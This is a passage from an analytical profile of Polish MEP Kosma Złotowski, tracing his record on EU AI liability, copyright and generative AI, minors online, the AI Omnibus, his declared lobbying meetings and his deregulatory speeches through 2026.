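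The consequences are clearest for a phone app that wrongly tells a patient that a mole is harmless. The adopted directive covers the app. With Złotowski's amendments, the patient would probably have had no claim under that directive, and his 2025 opinion would have meant no AI Liability Directive either. The patient would have had to rely on national fault law and would have faced the problem of evidence that the Commission had set out to solve.

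It was fair for Złotowski to cite the earlier directive against the new proposal in 2025, since Parliament had passed it even though he had lost the argument over software. But he had opposed several of the provisions that made the directive adequate, so it is hard to believe that its adequacy was his main reason for opposing the second law. A general preference for lighter liability explains both positions better.

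In 2020, Złotowski wanted insurance for every user and, apparently, high minimum amounts. By May 2023, he was proposing exemptions for whole classes of software. The EU had adopted much more technology law by 2025, which may account for some of his opposition to another directive, but it does not explain this earlier change, because he proposed the exemptions before the AI Act or the revised Product Liability Directive had passed.

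### Declared meetings

Złotowski declared meeting six organisations as rapporteur on the AI Liability Directive, according to MP of the Week, a website that republishes Parliament's records of members' meetings. Before presenting his draft, he met Cisco, the network equipment company, on 25 September 2024, the chipmaker Qualcomm on 7 November and the European Consumer Organisation on 21 January 2025. After presenting it, he met two organisations on 4 February: BSA, a software industry association, and the International Federation of the Phonographic Industry, which represents record companies. He met AI Chamber, an AI business association, on 9 April.

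Five of the six therefore represented businesses. The only consumer group met him a week before the debate, by which time he had probably settled his position. The list does not record what anyone said, and his 2023 amendments show that he favoured lighter liability before any of these meetings, so there is no good reason to credit the lobbyists with changing his mind.

### The withdrawal

On 11 February 2025, two weeks after Złotowski presented his draft, the Commission announced that it planned to withdraw the proposal, citing "no foreseeable agreement". Cynthia Kroet reported in the Euronews article *Lawmakers reject Commission decision to scrap planned AI liability rules* that the Commission would leave the file open if Parliament and the Council committed to working extensively on it over the following year.

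Voss called the plan a "strategic mistake". Andreas Schwab, a fellow German from the same party group, disagreed and suggested revisiting liability in two years. Kim van Sparrentak, a Dutch Green, said the purpose had been to protect people and small firms, never "to bully companies".

Złotowski, IMCO's rapporteur on the proposal, welcomed the announcement when the committee met on 18 February, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, right and left at loggerheads*. He wanted to abandon the proposal, but the political groups' coordinators decided to continue work on it. He was still objecting in March, according to Agence Europe's *In European Parliament, directive on artificial intelligence liability given fragile reprieve*.

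Złotowski was also opposing a directive that his own country's government had expressed interest in continuing. Poland, then governed by PiS's domestic rivals, held the presidency of the Council in the first half of 2025.

IMCO adopted his opinion on 20 May by 32 votes to 15, as reported in Agence Europe's *MEPs deem directive on AI liability “premature” and “superfluous”*. The ECR had far fewer than 32 members on the committee, so he needed votes from other groups. Support from Schwab and Hahn suggests that at least some came from the EPP and Renew.

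This was a success for a member of a small group, but it came more than three months after the Commission's announcement and cannot have caused it. The January draft is unlikely to have caused it either, because the Commission usually spends much longer than two weeks preparing its annual programme and had also heard objections from governments and industry. The opinion may have mattered more afterwards. The Commission had offered to keep the file open if Parliament wanted to work on it, and the vote showed that a large majority in one of the committees did not. JURI could have ignored the opinion, and Voss had planned a draft report for June and a committee vote for January 2026.

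The Commission formally withdrew the proposal on 6 October 2025. Parliament could still have asked the EU's Court of Justice to annul the withdrawal, but JURI voted against this on 3 December. Bertuzzi (2025), in *Withdrawal of AI liability proposal won't face challenge by EU lawmakers*, reports an "overwhelming majority" and attributes the result mainly to opposition from the centre-right. Progressive members also held back because they did not want to damage their case in another lawsuit.

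## Role since the 2024 election

Złotowski wrote his opinion on AI liability early in his third term in the European Parliament. He won re-election on 9 June 2024, again in the Kuyavian-Pomeranian constituency. PiS won 36.2% of the national vote and 20 of Poland's 53 seats, finishing second to the Civic Coalition, the alliance around Civic Platform, which won 37.1% of the vote. The ECR began the term with 78 of Parliament's 720 members, a slightly larger share than before.

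### Quaestor and committee member

In July 2024 Parliament elected Złotowski as a quaestor in the second round of voting, according to the ECR Group's *ECR MEP Kosma Złotowski elected Quaestor of the European Parliament*. He said he wanted to make the institution friendlier, more modern, and more open to members and citizens whatever language they speak. Quaestors serve for two and a half years, so his term runs until January 2027.

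The five quaestors sit on the Bureau, which decides on Parliament's budget, staff and organisation. They advise it, but only the President and the 14 vice-presidents vote. Złotowski's official profile says he is responsible for office furniture and equipment, members' exhibitions, notices on Parliament's premises, the library, and permission to film in the buildings. He also belongs to a Bureau working group on language services. The post brings him into contact with members of every group but gives him no power over legislation.

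He is still a full member of TRAN and a substitute on IMCO and JURI. He is also a substitute on PETI, which handles petitions from citizens, and on EMPL, the employment committee.

### Copyright and generative AI

His most detailed AI work since the liability opinion has been on copyright. JURI began an own-initiative report on the subject with Axel Voss as rapporteur, and Złotowski became the ECR's shadow rapporteur in May 2025.

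Training a generative model involves copying large amounts of text, images or music, much of it under copyright. The EU's 2019 copyright directive lets anyone with lawful access to a work copy it for text and data mining (automated analysis) unless the rights holder has opted out. Research organisations may do this for scientific research even if the rights holder objects. The directive predates today's chatbots, and people disagree about whether the general exception covers training them.

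Voss thought that it did not. In his draft, he proposed a new or wider exception with an opt-out, and asked the Commission to make AI providers pay for protected content immediately. He also wanted courts to presume that any provider that had not fully disclosed its training material had used the protected works in question, and the provider could not rebut this.

*Copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2025), the European Parliament's list of amendments to Voss's draft, contains more than 40 from Złotowski. In Amendment 103 he argued that the existing exceptions were meant to cover uses including AI training. He cited a press release from the time of the directive, in which Parliament said the general exception would help develop AI. The press release shows that members had AI in mind, but not that they had thought about systems whose output competes with the works they were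 trained on.

His argument in Amendment 61, which is based on the AI Act, is better. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs under the copyright directive, and that requirement would make little sense if the directive's exception had nothing to do with training.

Złotowski sided partly with the technology companies, but he also backed some protections for rights holders. In Amendment 257 he replaced the duty to pay with a call to respect rights holders' freedom to license their work and to strengthen enforcement and transparency. Amendment 124 excludes pirated material from lawful use.

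In Amendment 76, Złotowski conceded that rights holders may find it hard to use opt-outs or check that companies obey them. An author's chance of being paid depends on whether the opt-out works. A company that trains a model on a Polish novel breaks the law if it takes the text from a pirate site. If the publisher has put the novel online with a valid opt-out, the company needs a licence, but if there is no opt-out, it can copy the novel for free.

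His main remedy was a voluntary register of opt-outs, possibly run by the EU's intellectual property office. A register could help both sides, since companies would have one place to check. Authors without a publisher or a collecting society would probably be the least likely to use it.

He was less consistent on transparency. Amendment 145 keeps Voss's statement that providers should list every protected work they used, but that statement is in the recitals, and Parliament puts its actual requests in the numbered paragraphs. In Amendment 328, which changes one of those paragraphs, he removed the request for full documentation of sources and asked the Commission to focus on the summary of training content that the AI Act already requires, with a simpler version for small firms. An author could easily read such a summary without learning whether a particular book was in the data.

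The table compares the draft and his amendments with the text JURI adopted, which is in the European Parliament's *Report on copyright and generative artificial intelligence* (2026). The first two entries in the last column come from COMMUNIA's *INI on copyright and generative AI* (2026), a commentary by an association that campaigns for the public domain.

| Subject | Voss's draft | Złotowski's amendments | JURI's text |
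| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Existing exceptions cover AI training | No | Yes | Yes |
| Immediate duty to pay | Yes | No | No |
| Provider fails to disclose its training material | Presumption of use that it cannot rebut | Possible presumption of use | Presumption of use that it can rebut |
| List of every protected work | Yes | In the recitals only | Yes, in the recitals |

JURI moved towards Złotowski on the first three points, but he was not the only one seeking these changes. The Social Democrats, who had far more votes to offer Voss than the ECR did, also proposed deleting the duty to pay, making the presumption rebuttable and recognising that the general exception covers training.

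In Amendment 40, Złotowski wrote that the cultural and creative industries account for 6.9% of the EU's GDP. Three Spanish Social Democrats proposed a different figure, about 4% of value added. The JURI committee put both figures in the same sentence. GDP and value added measure nearly the same thing, so the two figures cannot describe the same set of industries. The committee seems to have accepted both proposals without checking whether they were consistent.

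His group, the ECR, was divided. Mario Mantovani, an Italian colleague in the group, argued in Amendments 112 and 291 that the exception does not cover generative AI training. He also kept the duty to pay, provided that rights holders could still refuse a licence. Złotowski's amendments therefore show his own position better than the ECR's.

JURI adopted the report on 28 January 2026 by 17 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *MEPs want to protect and remunerate copyrighted works used by generative AI*. In the European Parliament's *Protect copyrighted work used by generative AI, say Legal Affairs MEPs*, Voss said creators were entitled to "transparency, legal certainty, and fair compensation".

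Groups with opposing interests welcomed different parts of JURI's text. In *European Parliament's Committee calls for legislative intervention to protect authors' rights* (2026), GESAC, which represents authors' societies, welcomed the call for new legislation. COMMUNIA welcomed the recognition of the exceptions but warned that ambiguous wording could create legal uncertainty for researchers and developers of public-interest AI. The wording is indeed ambiguous, since JURI also wrote that the legal conditions for training still needed clarification.

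The full Parliament adopted the resolution on 10 March 2026 by 460 votes to 71, with 88 abstentions. According to Parliament's official summary, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, members found current copyright law insufficient for licensing material to generative AI and recommended an additional legal framework. This was a defeat for Złotowski on the broadest question, because he had called the existing framework "sufficient" in Amendment 67. The resolution does not bind the Commission and does not itself change the law.

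### Minors online

In March 2025 Złotowski became shadow rapporteur for an IMCO report on protecting minors online. Christel Schaldemose, a Danish Social Democrat, was the rapporteur. The report's best-known proposal was a common minimum age of 16 for social media, video platforms and AI companions (chatbots that act as a friend or partner). Children could use them from 13 with their parents' permission. Members also wanted action against addictive design and against AI tools that make fake nude images.

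In the debate on 25 November 2025, Złotowski compared the internet to a forest where children can explore but also get lost. He said children needed education and responsible parents more than another layer of EU bureaucracy. He argued that a social media ban from the Commission would breach subsidiarity, the principle that the EU should act only where member states cannot do the job well enough themselves. His exact wording is uncertain because this account relies on a machine translation of his Polish speech, published by Partei des Fortschritts, a small German party.

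Families and governments differ on how much freedom a teenager should have, which is a good reason to let each country set its own age limit. But the large platforms operate across the EU, and 27 age limits could mean 27 sets of rules for them. Złotowski had complained about this kind of fragmentation in his own 2022 report on trade barriers. The proposal was also less strict than what he was arguing against, because it let parents decide once a child turned 13.

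Parliament adopted the report the next day by 483 votes to 92, with 86 abstentions. Like the copyright resolution, it is not binding.

### The Council of Europe convention

According to MP of the Week, Złotowski became a shadow rapporteur on 9 December 2025 for the EU's conclusion of the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a file that IMCO and LIBE handled jointly. The EU signed the convention in September 2024, and "conclusion" is the later step that binds it. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states, is separate from the EU.

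Countries that join the convention must ensure that AI systems respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout their use. It fully covers public authorities and companies acting for them. For other companies, each party can apply the convention's obligations directly or take other suitable measures. National security is exempt. The AI Act already does much of this inside the EU, so the convention matters more for countries without such a law.

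Parliament can only accept or reject a treaty of this kind, which leaves a shadow rapporteur little to negotiate. Złotowski declared no meetings on the file, and his view of the convention is unclear.

### The AI Omnibus

The Commission proposed the AI Omnibus in November 2025 to simplify the AI Act before most of its duties had begun. Złotowski had negotiated the original Act for the ECR in IMCO, but Piotr Müller, also of PiS, was the group's shadow rapporteur there for the Omnibus. Assita Kanko of Belgium spoke for the group in LIBE.

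MP of the Week lists Złotowski as shadow rapporteur for an opinion from 20 December 2025 but names only the two lead committees. He must have followed the opinion in one of his other committees. The most likely are JURI and TRAN, with TRAN a candidate because the Omnibus also amends the EU's civil aviation law.

Parliament approved the final text on 16 June 2026, according to PISM's *The Omnibus AI package weakens EU artificial intelligence regulation*, an analysis from the Polish Institute of International Affairs. These are the main changes:

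- AI in regulated products has until 2 August 2028 to comply, eight months longer than listed high-risk systems.
- Some duties on transparency and on labelling AI-generated content moved to 2 December 2026.
- Developers of any AI system may use sensitive data, such as information on health or ethnic origin, to detect bias. Previously only providers of high-risk systems could do so.
- Companies must promote AI literacy, where they previously had to ensure it.
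- The Act now bans AI systems that generate sexual content without the consent of the person shown.

The ECR voted for the text in committee but wanted it to go further. In the ECR Group's *ECR backs AI Omnibus but warns*, Müller asked for realistic deadlines and the removal of duties that companies cannot carry out in practice. He also regretted the defeat of an ECR amendment that would have required the Commission to keep clear records of its exchanges with major AI providers. In the ECR Group's *AI Omnibus falls short of delivering real relief for Europe's innovators*, the group accused the EPP and Renew of talking about competitiveness and then voting against relief for small firms. After the final negotiations, Müller complained that the law still put too much emphasis on "compliance and control", according to the ECR Group. None of these statements quotes Złotowski, so they show only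 his group's position.

PISM makes the opposite complaint, arguing that the changes mainly benefit large American providers and penalise European companies that had prepared for the original dates. It also reports that 130 non-governmental organisations signed a letter calling the proposal the largest dismantling of digital rights in the EU's history.

The delay is easier to defend than the other changes, because the technical standards that companies needed were late. But PISM also objects that the EU revised the Act before anyone could see how it worked. Złotowski had made a similar argument against the AI Liability Directive, and the Omnibus will delay the evidence he wanted to wait for.

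### Whom he met

MP of the Week lists 109 meetings that Złotowski declared between 24 July 2024 and 21 May 2026. He held 42 of them as a shadow rapporteur. Half of those 42 were about transport, mostly passenger rights, and 15 were about copyright and AI.

The list of copyright meetings is fairly balanced. Eight were with rights holders or groups that defend intellectual property, including the Motion Picture Association, the Polish authors' society ZAiKS and the record industry. Four were with Meta and three associations for technology or AI companies. Another was with CD Projekt Red, a Polish games studio with an interest in both sides. The list has no names for the organisations at the other two meetings, so Parliament's register is the better source for individual entries.

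Ten of the 15 meetings took place before 16 September 2025, the date on the list of amendments. The last three took place in October, while members were working on compromises, and were all with rights holders. In May 2026, after the final vote, he also met News Corporation about AI and copyright.

His five meetings on minors online were with OpenAI, Microsoft, two advertising bodies and the organisation behind Europe's age ratings for video games. The list of these meetings includes no children's charity or parents' group.

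He also declared meetings on general AI policy with Apple and OpenAI in late 2024 and with the US Chamber of Commerce in February 2025. He declared no meetings under the AI Omnibus's procedure number, although he discussed simplifying digital rules with two business associations in November 2025, a week before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

The meetings register leaves out people who only wrote to him or phoned his office, and it cannot show where an amendment came from. In the copyright file, his Amendment 257 is nearly identical to one from Maravillas Abadía Jover, a Spanish EPP member, and part of his Amendment 216 closely matches one from Mantovani. The members may have shared drafts, or an outside group may have sent the same text to several offices. Both practices are common in Brussels.

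### Speeches on regulation

Złotowski has argued in plenary since 2024 that the EU regulates too much. That October he called for an end to rules that deter investment in AI, according to Partei des Fortschritts. In December he said that overlapping laws were becoming a maze for small firms, citing the AI Act and the proposed AI Liability Directive as examples. He warned that Europe would be "technologically colonised" and left to buy other countries' products.

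On 7 May 2025 Złotowski said that innovation needed money but, above all, friendlier rules. He called the withdrawal of the liability proposal the best test of whether the Commission was serious, and complained that it had already taken four months, though it had been announced just under three months earlier.

He gave no figures in these speeches for the cost of AI rules, and regulation only partly explains Europe's weak position. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on competitiveness, which Złotowski cited in his copyright amendments, criticises the EU's regulatory burden but also calls for at least €750 billion of extra investment a year, partly funded by joint borrowing.

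Złotowski often blames climate policy more than digital law. In a debate on red tape in March 2025, he said that chemical plants in Janikowo, a town in his constituency, would soon close because of the European Green Deal.

Złotowski supports airlines' duties to passengers, though he dislikes burdens on business. In June 2025 he attacked a plan by national governments to raise the delay that entitles passengers to compensation from three hours to four. His own amendments would include hand luggage in the ticket price and let a child sit next to an accompanying adult at no extra charge. That November he told Parliament that green fuel requirements, not passengers' rights, were driving up airlines' costs.

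He returned to deregulation on 21 October 2026, when he spoke in a debate on cutting costs and unnecessary reporting duties for entrepreneurs, according to his official profile. His written questions to the Commission the following month were about the Chinese company JD.com's acquisition of the electronics retailer Ceconomy and a permanent end to Russian oil imports.
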